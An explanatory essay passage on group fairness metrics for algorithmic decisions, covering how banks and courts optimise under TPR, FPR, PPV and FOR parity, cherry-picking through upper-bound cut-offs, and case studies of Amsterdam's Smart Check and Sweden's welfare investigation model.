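The bank may refer many applicants to a loan officer, half of them in this example, and they aren't the doubtful cases. It makes strong applicants from Group 1 wait for a loan officer while it immediately approves people from Group 2 with the same score. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem still applies to the whole process, including the loan officer's decisions. They suggest that the process might still count as procedurally fair if the loan officer never made a mistake, but then the bank would need the model only to save time.

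## What does a decision maker do when required to meet one of them?

A fairness requirement specifies which rates must match, but the decision maker chooses how to match them. A bank or a court will usually choose the way that least compromises its own goals.

Suppose a bank gains 7 from a loan that the borrower repays and loses 3 on a default. Lending to an applicant who repays with probability p earns the bank 7p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 0.3. Without a fairness requirement, the bank does best by lending to everyone above 0.3, whatever their group. More generally, the best cut-off is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. A single cut-off usually violates all four parities when the groups' probabilities are distributed differently.

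### Separate cut-offs under TPR and FPR parity

If the bank has to approve 80% of the reliable applicants in a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 60%, it needs 480 reliable borrowers from that group. It can then only influence how many defaulters it accepts along with them. Applicants with a 90% chance of repaying bring one defaulter for every nine reliable borrowers, while applicants with a 50% chance bring one for every reliable borrower. The bank therefore accepts the fewest defaulters if it starts with the applicants most likely to repay and works down until it has approved 80% of the reliable ones. This rule is a lower-bound cut-off, since the bank approves everyone above a certain probability of repaying.

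FPR parity fixes the number of defaulters who get loans. The bank wants as many reliable borrowers as possible for each defaulter it accepts, so it again lends first to the applicants most likely to repay.

The bank then compares the possible common rates and picks the most profitable. The cut-off usually ends up above 0.3 in one group and below it in the other, because the bank has to lower the rate in one group and raise it in the other. Within each group, however, it never refuses an applicant while approving a less promising one. Researchers had proved these results by 2017, and *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) extends this kind of analysis to approximate fairness requirements.

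### Refusing the most promising applicants

PPV parity gives the bank a different problem. If a share t of borrowers repay, the total profit on n loans is

$$(7t - 3(1-t)) \times n$$

Once t is fixed, only the number of loans matters, so the bank wants to make as many as it can at that repayment rate. Baumann and colleagues' *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* shows that the best way to do this depends on whether t is above or below the group's base rate.

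If t is above the base rate, lending to the whole group would give too low a repayment rate, so the bank has to leave some people out. It keeps the most borrowers by leaving out the least reliable. If t is below the base rate, lending to the whole group would give too high a repayment rate. The bank then keeps the most borrowers by using an upper-bound cut-off, which leaves out the most reliable.

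To prove the second case, consider the lowest repayment rate the bank could get from n loans to the group, which comes from lending to the n least reliable applicants. As n grows, this rate rises from about zero to the base rate, so at some n it equals t. With more loans than that, the repayment rate would exceed t whichever applicants the bank chose. The bank therefore makes the most loans by approving these n applicants and refusing everyone more reliable. The proof assumes that groups are large, with people at every probability of repayment, and that loans are profitable at a repayment rate of t. If they lose money at that rate, the bank makes as few as it can.

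False omission rate (FOR) parity is the mirror image of positive predictive value parity. For a given FOR, the decision maker wants to refuse as many people as possible. If the required FOR is above a group's base rate, it refuses the group's most promising members.

Baumann and colleagues use two synthetic populations to show how a bank might choose a repayment rate below a group's base rate. Each population has one group with a base rate of 0.39 and another with a base rate of 0.60. The gain is 7 and the loss is 3, and the populations differ only in the size of the second group.

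| | Groups of equal size | Second group one-tenth the size of the first |
|---|---|---|
| PPVs with a single cut-off of 0.30 | 51% and 63% | 51% and 63% |
| Common PPV under parity | 60% | 56% |
| Who gets a loan, base rate 0.39 | Applicants above 0.44 | Applicants above 0.37 |
| Who gets a loan, base rate 0.60 | Applicants above 0.08 | Applicants below 0.84 |

In the last column, the bank refuses the best applicants in the smaller group. The distributions that Baumann and colleagues used imply that these applicants make up about 12% of the group and that nine in ten of them would repay, compared with 56% of those who get a loan.

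The bank refuses the strongest applicants in the smaller group so that it can make more loans in the larger one. Suppose the larger group has 10,000 members and the smaller has 1,000. If the bank lends to everyone in the smaller group, 60% of them repay, so the repayment rate among borrowers in the larger group must also be 60%. The bank then needs a cut-off of 0.44 in the larger group and can make about 4,070 loans there. If it refuses the 120 or so strongest applicants in the smaller group, the common rate falls to 56% and it can make about 5,280 loans in the larger group.

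In the first population too, even though both groups have ordinary cut-offs, PPV parity makes loans harder to get for the group that already gets fewer of them. With a single cut-off, the group with the lower base rate has the lower PPV. To equalize PPV, the bank requires a 44% chance of repayment from that group but only 8% from the other.

*Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) gives a condition that rules out upper-bound cut-offs under PPV parity. If the lowest group PPV under the single cut-off is at least as high as the highest group base rate, the best rule uses a lower-bound cut-off in every group. This condition always holds when no group's base rate exceeds the single cut-off, so it tends to hold for lenders to whom defaults are very costly. It is sufficient but not necessary. Both populations in the table fail it, since the lowest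 PPV (51%) is below the highest base rate (60%), but only one of them leads to an upper-bound cut-off. When the condition fails, Zeng and colleagues recommend considering another fairness metric.

An upper-bound cut-off is an extreme case of cherry-picking, which means choosing a weaker candidate over a stronger one from the same group. *Cherry on the Cake* (Favier and Calders, 2024) gives the example of a college where the women it admits graduate more often than the men. The college has to equalise the rates but doesn't want to admit fewer men. It could achieve PPV parity by lowering the cut-off for women and admitting many borderline applicants, some of whom would do well. But its overworked staff don't want many more students, so they propose achieving parity by admitting a few women who are almost certain to drop out.

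A developer might cherry-pick without noticing, though people usually discuss cherry-picking as a deliberate way around a fairness rule. Favier and Calders prove that, for a wide range of constraints, simply looking for the best-performing model that satisfies the rule can produce it. Cherry-picking could also reinforce prejudice. If a firm hires the weaker of two young applicants to meet a constraint on age, colleagues who already think young people are lazy will see a new employee who does badly.

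### Detention under PPV and FOR parity

Baumann and colleagues also applied their rules to ProPublica's data on COMPAS. They trained their own model to predict reoffending and considered three imaginary courts. All three count a correct decision as 1 and a wrong decision as −1, except that the second counts detaining a harmless defendant as −10 and the third counts releasing a reoffender as −10. Each pair of figures gives Caucasian defendants first (base rate 0.40) and non-Caucasian defendants second (base rate 0.49).

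| | Both errors equally bad | Wrongful detention ten times as bad | Missed reoffender ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off for detention | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| PPVs with the single cut-off | 65% and 68% | 92% and 92% | 42% and 50% |
| FORs with the single cut-off | 30% and 34% | 38% and 46% | 11% and 11% |
| Cut-offs under PPV parity | 0.52 and 0.49 | 0.84 and 0.85 | 0.27 and 0.05 |
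| Cut-offs under FOR parity | 0.57 and 0.47 | 0.98 and 0.62 | 0.16 and 0.15 |

The third court is so worried about missing a reoffender that it detains anyone with at least a 15% risk. This includes most defendants, so each group's PPV is close to its base rate, and PPV is eight points lower for Caucasians. Under PPV parity, this counts as a problem with the detention of Caucasians, because a smaller share of those detained would have reoffended.

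The court can close the PPV gap by releasing low-risk Caucasians, which raises the Caucasian PPV, or by detaining more low-risk non-Caucasians, which lowers the non-Caucasian PPV. It does both, and because it cares relatively little about jailing harmless people, it ends up detaining almost every non-Caucasian defendant. It jails a non-Caucasian defendant with a 6% risk of reoffending but releases a Caucasian defendant with a 26% risk. The FORs were equal before, but now 18% of the Caucasians whom the court releases would reoffend, compared with 3% of the non-Caucasians.

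FOR parity has a similar effect on the second court. With its single cut-off, 46% of the non-Caucasians and 38% of the Caucasians it releases would reoffend. To equalise these rates, the court detains non-Caucasians whose risk is 62% or higher and releases nearly all Caucasians, including those with a risk of 97%.

Across the three courts, the two requirements lower the non-Caucasian cut-off in four of the six cases and never raise it. FPR parity, by contrast, raised the cut-off for African American defendants in Baumann and Heitz's detention example. The difference comes from how each metric responds to a higher base rate. With a single cut-off, the group with more predicted reoffenders tends to have both a higher FPR, which makes it look too harshly treated, and a higher PPV, which makes it look too leniently treated.

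Baumann and colleagues add that if there were far fewer non-Caucasian defendants, PPV parity could lead the third court to release those with the highest risk. They point out that the same predictions look fair or unfair depending on the court's priorities, since the PPVs are equal at a cut-off of 0.85 but not at 0.15. They take this as evidence against Northpointe's view that the PPV and the FOR are enough to judge how a tool treats different groups.

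### Enforcing both halves of sufficiency

Full sufficiency causes a different kind of unfairness within groups. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants in each of two groups:

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 30 |
| 30% | 40 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 70 |

If the bank approves everyone with an 80% chance of repaying, the PPV is 80% in both groups, but the FOR is 30% in Group A and 10% in Group B. The bank can't lower Group A's FOR without also lowering its PPV. To equalize the FORs while keeping the PPV at 80%, it would have to raise Group B's FOR to 30%. It can do that only by refusing 28 of the 30 strong applicants in Group B, who are as likely to repay as the two it approves.

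For any PPV above the base rates, a lower-bound cut-off gives each group its lowest possible FOR. These minimum FORs usually differ, and only the group with the highest minimum can keep its cut-off. In every other group, the decision maker has to refuse some good applicants while keeping the PPV the same, for example by holding a lottery among those above a cut-off. Baumann and colleagues prove that the best rule under full sufficiency therefore treats people unfairly within all but one of the groups. With more groups, fewer combinations of PPV and FOR are possible for all of them, and there may be none.

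*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* gives a method for finding the best rule when the number of possible scores is limited, as it is in most real systems. The loss of accuracy can be small. For American credit scores, accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.8% when the method imposed sufficiency between white and Black people. In California income data, with men and women as the groups, it fell from 81.9% to 81.7%.

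But accuracy doesn't show who is made worse off. In the credit data, the PPV for Black people rose from 79% to 91%, which means fewer of them qualified. Among Black people who did not qualify, the share who would have repaid rose from 13% to 23%. The PPV for white people stayed at 91%, and the method needed a more complicated rule than a cut-off to decide which of them qualified.

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, object to using lotteries to enforce separation because two people with identical files can get different decisions, and because it is hard to hold anyone accountable for the result. Making decisions worse for one group may also help nobody in the other. A firm with a fixed number of interviews is an exception, because each good candidate it passes over in one group leaves a place for someone else.

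These problems give the bank a practical reason to drop half of sufficiency, and this reason doesn't depend on calling anyone's treatment morally irrelevant. If the bank has to meet only PPV parity or only FOR parity, it can return to a plain cut-off in each group. But that cut-off may be an upper bound, which weakens the reason, because the strongest applicants would then have no chance, whereas a lottery gives them some. Dropping half of separation avoids this risk, since TPR parity or FPR parity alone always leads to lower-bound cut-offs.

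### Partial enforcement

A less drastic option is to set γ, the minimum ratio between the groups' rates, below 1. Baumann and Heitz suggest solving the decision maker's problem for a range of values of γ, which shows how much worse the decision maker does as γ rises towards parity. In their detention example, the FPRs under a single cut-off already have a ratio of 0.6, so any γ up to 0.6 leaves the decisions unchanged. For a higher γ, the groups need different cut-offs.

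The right value of γ depends on the metric. If γ were 0.8, as in the four-fifths rule, the single cut-off would already be acceptable for all three imaginary courts, whether the requirement was PPV parity or FOR parity. The third court's PPVs of 42% and 50%, for example, have a ratio of 0.84. The single cut-off would also be acceptable for the bank that refused its best applicants, because PPVs of 51% and 63% have a ratio of 0.81. A tolerance this large would prevent the strange results described above, but only because none of these decision makers would have to change the single cut-off.

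Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove in *Fairness vs Performance* that cut-offs remain the best method at every level of partial enforcement. For any single metric of this kind, each group has its own cut-off, which may be a lower or an upper bound. The result doesn't cover full separation or full sufficiency, which require two rates to match at once.

They also show that upper-bound cut-offs can arise under requirements other than PPV and FOR parity. One of their examples could describe a treatment that helps patients who have a disease but harms those who do not. The fairness requirement compares the average benefit across all members of each group. When the permitted gap is fairly large, the best rule treats the patients most likely to be ill in both groups. As the permitted gap shrinks, the cut-off for one group falls until everyone in it is treated. If the gap shrinks further, the best rule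 starts withholding treatment from the patients in that group who are most likely to need it.

A decision maker who tightens a requirement step by step can therefore predict when the rule will have to exclude a group's strongest candidates. Once the rule approves everyone in that group, any further tightening has this effect.

### The dispute over separate cut-offs

Even ordinary lower-bound cut-offs are controversial when they differ between groups. If a bank uses a different cut-off for each race, it may refuse one applicant and approve another who is less likely to repay. Weerts and colleagues set out the common objection that this holds the groups to different standards and bases the decision on a trait that should be irrelevant.

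One reply is that the groups may already face different standards. Suppose a firm selects applicants by their predicted appraisal scores, and managers score women five points lower than men who perform equally well. A single cut-off of 70 then requires a woman to perform as well as a man who would score 75. Lowering the cut-off for women to 65 would hold both groups to the same standard of performance.

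The reply works only if the difference between the cut-offs matches the bias in the scores, and Weerts and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees this. An algorithm that maximises accuracy subject to a fairness constraint chooses the cut-offs that meet the constraint with the least loss of accuracy, without any information about how biased the managers were. Different cut-offs are also a poor remedy when the data are less informative about one group. If a disease often causes no symptoms in one group, a lower cut-off will mean more of its members are treated, but doctors still won't know which of them need it.

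The reply also supports some of the four metrics better than others. If the police arrest non-Caucasians for conduct that they overlook in Caucasians, recorded arrests overstate the risk that non-Caucasian defendants pose. A court would correct for this by raising the cut-off for detaining non-Caucasians. In the COMPAS data, FPR parity moves the cut-offs in that direction, while PPV parity moves them the other way for the first and third courts. A court that lowered the non-Caucasian cut-off to 0.05 couldn't defend this as a correction for biased policing.

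Another possible justification is that the same mistake may do more harm in one group than in another. For example, Weerts and colleagues note that wrongly refusing a loan is worse for someone whom other lenders also tend to turn down. If the bank counts this harm, its best cut-off for that person's group is lower. Favier and Calders likewise find treating groups differently easier to defend than treating members of the same group differently, since it may compensate for social bias or be part of an affirmative action policy. None of these arguments could justify choosing the weaker of two applicants from the same group.

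Hiding group membership from the algorithm may not avoid the problem. Wilms and Heitz applied an existing method to American income data. The method looks for the best trade-offs between accuracy and equal rates of positive decisions, and it had no access to the protected attribute when making decisions. When they required the gap in these rates between the groups to be small, the method still produced something close to a separate cut-off for each group, presumably because other features revealed group membership. Wilms and Heitz ask whether a law that treats explicit group cut-offs as discrimination should treat a model like this the same way.

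## How can one choose among the four in a given case?

Choosing among the four parities means deciding whose complaint counts, and the answer can differ between a loan, a diagnosis and a fraud investigation. Baumann and Heitz recommend working through the moral questions in a fixed order before picking a metric. This also helps prevent people with an interest in the result from looking at the rates first and then picking the metric that makes their side look best.

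### Questions to answer before looking at the rates

Their procedure goes from the benefit to the groups, the justifier and its relevant values. With the problems of measurement and enforcement added, the questions are:

1. What does the decision do to people? Work out how someone fares under each of the four combinations of decision and outcome. If the decision makes no difference to people with a certain outcome, there is no point in comparing how often they get it.
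2. Which socially salient groups might it treat unequally?
3. What gives someone a claim? If it is a fact about the person that the outcome records, such as needing help or having done nothing wrong, compare people with the same outcome. This leads to TPR or FPR parity. If people rely on the decision, or can demand equally good grounds for it, compare people with the same decision. This leads to PPV or FOR parity.
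4. Which mistake wrongs someone? If it is wrongly getting D=1, the metric is FPR or PPV parity. If it is wrongly getting D=0, the metric is TPR or FOR parity. If both mistakes wrong people, half a standard isn't enough.
5. What would enforcement do? Check that the decision maker can measure the rate and change it, and that the likely way of equalising it doesn't leave everyone worse off.

For example, a city may investigate some welfare applications, where D=1 means an investigation and Y=1 means that the application contains a serious error. An investigation is a burden, since officials may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home, and payments may be delayed. People who filled in their application correctly have a claim to be left alone because of what they did, not because of anything the city decided. The mistake that wrongs them is an unnecessary investigation, which points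 to FPR parity.

The hardest judgement concerns applicants who did make a serious error. They have no right to avoid investigation, but if the city catches a larger share of them in one group than in another, it enforces its rules selectively. Anyone who thinks this is unfair should also require TPR parity, or at least report the TPRs.

### The Aequitas fairness tree

*Aequitas* offers a shorter method, a decision tree that its developers worked out with policymakers. They made it because data scientists and policymakers had complained before the toolkit's release that it had too many metrics and no guidance on how to connect them to a real problem. The user first says whether the intervention will punish or help people. For a punitive intervention, the relevant mistakes are false positives, so the user compares FPRs or false discovery rates. For an assistive one, the relevant mistakes are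 false negatives, so the user compares false negative rates or FORs.

So far, this agrees with the questions above, but the two differ in how to choose the denominator. The questions above base the choice on where people's claims come from, whereas the tree's developers also consider how many people the programme can reach.

In one of their case studies, an American city wanted to offer preventive help to the 150 people most likely to reoffend within six months, out of about 400,000 who had repeatedly been in contact with the criminal justice system. The model they selected was correct for 73% of its top 150, compared with 43% for the city's existing method and 4.4% for a random choice. Because the intervention was assistive and could reach so few people, they chose FOR parity over parity in false negative rates. The FOR was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people, which they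 counted as a bias in the model.

They had good reason to reject false negative rates. If 4.4% of 400,000 people (about 17,600) would reoffend, a programme with 150 places will miss at least 99% of those who would, so the false negative rates of large groups will be almost the same whomever the city picks.

But FOR parity has a similar problem. When a programme selects almost no one, a group's FOR is close to its base rate. The city picked 0.055% of the African Americans in the pool. To lower their FOR from 5.6% to 3.5%, it would have had to pick about 2.2% of them, or roughly 2,000 people, without a single mistake. The programme had 150 places. The gap in FORs shows that African Americans in the pool were at higher risk, but very little about how the model treated them.

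The ratio of TPRs is more informative. If the model was right about 73% of the people it picked from each race, it reached about 0.7% of the African Americans who would reoffend and 0.6% of the white people who would. By this measure, African Americans did slightly better, though the figure for white people depends on only about 15 people. A programme's small size is a reason to compare ratios of TPRs instead of ratios of false negative rates, but not a reason to compare people who received the same decision.

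The first branch of the tree has problems too. Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, reads it as a principle of compensation, which requires equality in the harms a system causes but not in the benefits it gives. He objects that this allows arbitrarily large inequalities in benefits. A parole system could mistakenly release far more dangerous prisoners of one race than of another and still pass. He also doubts that one can always say who is worse off, since releasing a dangerous prisoner may be good for the prisoner and bad for the public.

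Welfare investigations can blur the line between punishing and helping, even for a single person. An investigation burdens someone whose application is correct. But for someone who made an honest mistake, an early check may prevent a large debt to the city when the error is discovered later. The same programme can therefore be punitive for people with Y=0 and assistive for some people with Y=1.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

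Amsterdam tried to build a fair model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications for investigation, which caseworkers had done until then. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organisation, obtained the model and had the city run tests on its data.

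The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged everyone with a score above 0.56. The features didn't include gender or nationality. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could have learned the investigators' prejudices.

The first two rows of this table give the rates that Lighthouse Reports published for the original model, with the false discovery rate converted to the PPV. The last two rows follow from them.

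| Who would press the metric | Metric | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with no serious error | FPR parity | 26% | 44% | Non-Dutch |
| Applicants under investigation | PPV parity | 60% | 67% | Dutch |
| Applicants with a serious error | TPR parity | 44% | 59% | Non-Dutch, if investigation harms them |
| Applicants who were passed over | FOR parity | 40% | 52% | Non-Dutch, if undetected errors lead to debts |

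The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applications deserved investigation. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, so these data probably contain an unusually high share of problem cases, and the rates may not hold for ordinary applicants.

An innocent person under investigation belongs to two rows of the table. She can rightly complain that innocent people like her were much more likely to be flagged than innocent Dutch people if she is not Dutch, or that the city had weaker grounds for investigating Dutch people than non-Dutch people if she is.

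The first complaint is stronger than the Dutch applicant's, which relies on the outcome test. A gap in PPVs can arise even if the city applies the same cut-off to everyone. The gap also matters less to her, since innocent Dutch applicants were more likely than innocent non-Dutch applicants to be left alone.

The city has a reason to want a high PPV overall, because each fruitless investigation wastes staff time, but this doesn't require the PPV to be equal across groups. A city that cares only about efficiency would prefer a PPV of 90% in one group and 70% in another to 65% in both. Equal PPVs are more useful for answering the charge that the city suspects one group on weaker evidence. Leben connects this kind of defence with the view that designers are responsible mainly for what they intend. On this view, they intend to identify people correctly, and unequal error rates are a side effect.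 However, a city that has measured a side effect and could reduce it is responsible for leaving it in place.

### The metric Amsterdam chose

Amsterdam wanted to equalise a measure outside these four, the "false positive share", which is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by the number of people in the group. The city rejected the false discovery rate because it thought this measure focused too narrowly on efficiency and ignored the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

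The false positive share depends on both the FPR and the base rate p:

$$P(D=1, Y=0 \mid A=a) = FPR_a \times (1 - p_a)$$

The original model wrongly flagged 13.7% of all Dutch applicants and 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants. In terms of fair equality of chances, this metric treats a wrongful investigation as the only harm and gives everyone in the group an equal claim to avoid it, with no justifier. But people who made a serious error can't be wrongly flagged, so a group with many such people can have a low share even if its innocent members face a high risk. If the city had equalised the share at 15%, innocent non-Dutch applicants would still have faced a higher risk than innocent Dutch ones, with an FPR of about 37% compared with 28%.

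The metric makes more sense if communities are the ones with the complaint. Wrongful investigations may cause fear and distrust well beyond the people investigated, and that effect plausibly depends on how common such investigations are in the whole community.

To close the gap, the city retrained the model with different weights on past cases. Among cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to others, and it did the reverse among cases that did not. Afterwards, the false positive shares were almost equal, but the gap in false discovery rates had grown substantially. This was to be expected, because the model had already been right more often about the non-Dutch people it flagged, and flagging fewer of them probably left the clearest cases. The FPR gap between parents and non-parents also grew.

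When base rates differ, FPR parity and PPV parity can still hold together, and improving a model's accuracy for the group it serves worst may reduce several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in describing such a trade-off as mathematically guaranteed in that case.

In the summer of 2023, the city used the retrained model on nearly 1,600 real applications, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding errors. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, reversing the original bias, and women 22% more often than men.

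With so few applications, some of this could be chance. Suppose there were 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of all 1,600. A 22% difference would then mean it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men, and differences of that size often arise when the true rates are equal. But the city couldn't rule out discrimination, and it ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

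The city then returned to relying on its caseworkers. Its own analysis had found that they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The chosen metric should apply to the existing process as well as to the model that might replace it.

### Sweden's social insurance agency

Sweden's social insurance agency used a model to select people for investigation among parents who claimed compensation for staying at home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained the results of 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of the people investigated, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random. Outcomes are usually missing for people a model does not select, but the random sample makes it possible to estimate each group's base rate.

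The table shows the rate in the first group divided by the rate in the second. Y=1 means the investigators found a mistake, deliberate or not.

| Groups | Selected by the model | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a university degree | over 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

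For women, the choice between FPR and PPV parity hardly matters. Women without mistakes were more likely to be flagged than men without mistakes, and the agency was also wrong more often about the women it flagged. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men. In the other three comparisons, the two metrics favor different groups. FPR was much higher for people with a foreign background, without a degree or with a low income than for those they were compared with. PPV was lower for the other group in each comparison, though the difference was much smaller.

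These are ratios of very small numbers. The model selected about one in 190 of the 977,730 people who received the benefit, so the FPRs differ by less than a percentage point, and a tolerance of several points would have hidden a threefold difference in risk.

The results also depend on what counts as innocent. Someone who accidentally claimed for the wrong day has Y=1, so FPR parity doesn't protect them. When the agency estimated how much fraud there was, it classified every application with at least two wrongly paid days as fraud, without investigating intent. Almost a quarter of the applications with mistakes counted as fraud under this rule, but with a threshold of four days, just over 6% would have. If only deliberate fraud takes away a person's claim to be left alone, Y should be fraud, and FPRs based on mistakes leave out many people who still have that claim.

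### What public bodies have required

A Swedish supervisory body, the ISF, examined the same model in 2018 and concluded that it didn't treat people equally. It compared each group's share of the mistakes in the random sample with its share of the mistakes that the model found. This is TPR parity in another form, because

$$\text{share of mistakes found} = \text{share of all mistakes} \times \frac{TPR_a}{TPR}$$

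where the TPR without a subscript is the rate for everyone. The two shares match in every group only if all the groups have the same TPR.

The agency replied that it wasn't clear whether this was an accepted way to test equal treatment, and later designed its own test. In the first step, the agency compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people selected by the model. A group fails if its share at least doubles, falls by at least half, or changes by more than 30 percentage points. Only groups that fail go on to the second step, where the agency compares the group's share of the people selected with its share of the mistakes found. If these differ by more than ten percentage points, the group fails again, and lawyers at the agency decide whether the agency can still use the model.

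The first step is a very loose form of demographic parity, which would allow the model to select almost four times as many women as men. The second step resembles PPV parity, but a group that makes up less than 10% of the people selected would pass even if every investigation of its members found nothing, because its share of the mistakes found can't be more than ten points below its share of the people selected. When Lighthouse Reports applied the test to the 2017 data, only people with higher education failed the first step, and every group passed the second.

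The same model therefore fails the ISF's test and passes the agency's. The ISF checked whether the agency caught mistakes equally often in every group, while the agency's second step checks whether its investigations were equally well founded.

The agency also argued that selection for an investigation isn't a disadvantage, because a human always makes the final decision. Scantamburlo and colleagues would agree that one has to assess the whole decision system, not just the prediction. But the human decides only whether the parent keeps the money. The investigation itself is a burden, and a high enough score triggered it automatically, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. In Amsterdam, by contrast, an employee first checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, according to *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's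 entry on Smart Check. To test FPR parity there, one would need to know how often that employee sent innocent people on to an investigation, as well as how often the model flagged them.

The Swedish dispute never led to a ruling on the right metric. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025 into whether the selection complied with data protection law (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*). The agency stopped using the model during the inquiry, and IMY closed the case in November. The agency told Computer Weekly that it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act, which requires public authorities to assess risks to human rights before they use such systems. An amendment has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law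 Review, July 2026).

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions assessed a model that selects benefit claims for investigation. The department found statistically significant disparities in both "referral" and "outcome" for every protected characteristic it analysed. "Referral" presumably means how often each group was selected, and "outcome" how often the investigations found something wrong. If so, the department used demographic parity and PPV parity, neither of which measures how often innocent claimants in each group were investigated.

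### What claimants object to

Amsterdam consulted the people whom Smart Check would affect. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, met the city's staff several times from the autumn of 2021. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age, but they didn't choose between kinds of error. In March 2022 they asked the city to stop the experiment, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

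No parity metric can capture this objection, because it concerns how many people the system wrongly suspects, not how they are distributed across groups. Suppose in every group 3% of applicants commit fraud, and a model flags half of them and a tenth of everyone else. All four parities hold, yet out of 10,000 applicants, the model flags 150 who committed fraud and 970 who did not.

A survey of benefit recipients fits with the council's reaction. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that measures such as a right of appeal increased recipients' trust in AI for welfare decisions only slightly and didn't change their basic rejection of it. This is evidence about whether people want such a system at all, but it doesn't show how they rank false positives and false negatives. A city that wants to know how claimants weigh these errors would have to ask them directly, preferably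 expressing the errors as numbers of people instead of conditional probabilities.

Consultation would also help with the choice of groups. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide discrimination against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postal codes. Using more groups gives a more detailed picture, but each group then has fewer people, which makes its rates less certain.

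### When equal rates hurt both groups

In some cases, equalising any of these rates may be the wrong aim. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Unification, Extension, and Interpretation of Group Fairness Metrics for ML-Based Decision-Making*, argue that none of the standard metrics is morally appropriate in some contexts.

Their example, which Baumann and colleagues set out in full, is a new cancer drug. It cures everyone who takes it, but some patients suffer severe side effects for a year. D=1 is treatment, and Y=1 means that the patient would have no side effects. The example measures harm in disability-adjusted life years, where −1 is the loss of one year in full health. A patient who is cured without side effects has a utility of 0, an untreated patient −0.4, and a patient with side effects −0.8. If p is a patient's chance of avoiding side effects, treatment is better than no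 treatment when

$$-0.8\,(1-p) > -0.4, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > 0.5$$

The hospital, which pays for the drug and treating the side effects, also wants to treat only patients above 50%. Patients from a minority are more likely to have side effects, because the clinical trials didn't represent them well, so fewer of them get the drug.

If the hospital treated the same share of each group, on the grounds that the risk of side effects has no bearing on who deserves a cure, it would have to treat minority patients for whom the drug does more harm than good, withhold it from majority patients who would benefit, or both.

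Here is an invented version with 100 patients in each group. In the majority, 80 patients have an 80% chance of avoiding side effects and 20 have a 30% chance. In the minority, 40 have an 80% chance and 60 have a 30% chance. The table gives the average utility in each group:

| Rule | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone with p above 50% | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| Treat 60% of each group | −0.26 | −0.34 |
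| TPR of 80% in each group | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Both groups are worse off under either form of equality. TPR parity fails for the same reason as equal treatment rates. The minority includes 18 patients who would have no side effects but look risky beforehand, and the hospital can treat more of them only by also treating patients who look just as risky and will have side effects. In this example, PPV and FOR parity already hold when the hospital treats everyone above 50%, but only because both groups contain the same two kinds of patient.

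Equalising utility directly would avoid the mistake of counting every treatment as a benefit. But the minority can't do better than −0.30 with this drug, so the hospital could achieve equality only by making the majority worse off.

### Alternatives to equality

Baumann and colleagues therefore treat equality as only one possible pattern of justice. They describe three others:

- Maximin chooses the rule under which the worst-off group does as well as possible. It allows inequality when reducing it wouldn't help that group.
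- Prioritarianism maximises a weighted sum of the groups' average utilities and gives the worst-off group more weight.
- Sufficientarianism requires every group to reach a minimum level and allows inequality above it.

In the cancer example, maximin and prioritarianism both support treating the minority patients above 50%, since this gives the minority its highest possible average. They differ about the majority. Under maximin, the majority's utility doesn't matter as long as the majority is better off than the minority, so the hospital could refuse the drug to 40 of the 80 majority patients who would benefit and still satisfy the principle. Under prioritarianism, the majority's utility still has some weight, so the hospital has to treat all 80. Under sufficientarianism, the choice depends entirely on where the minimum is set. If the minimum is −0.32, only the first rule in the table is acceptable.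 If it is −0.35, all three are, and if it is −0.25, no rule is good enough for the minority.

Leben adds a view he calls libertarian, which accepts existing inequalities but doesn't allow a system to enlarge them. On this view, a gap in error rates is unfair only if it is larger than the gap in base rates. Smart Check's original model would fail even this test, since the FPRs of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differed by 18 percentage points and the base rates by about 13. But the principle is hard to justify for applicants who made no mistakes, since they aren't responsible for how many others in their group did.

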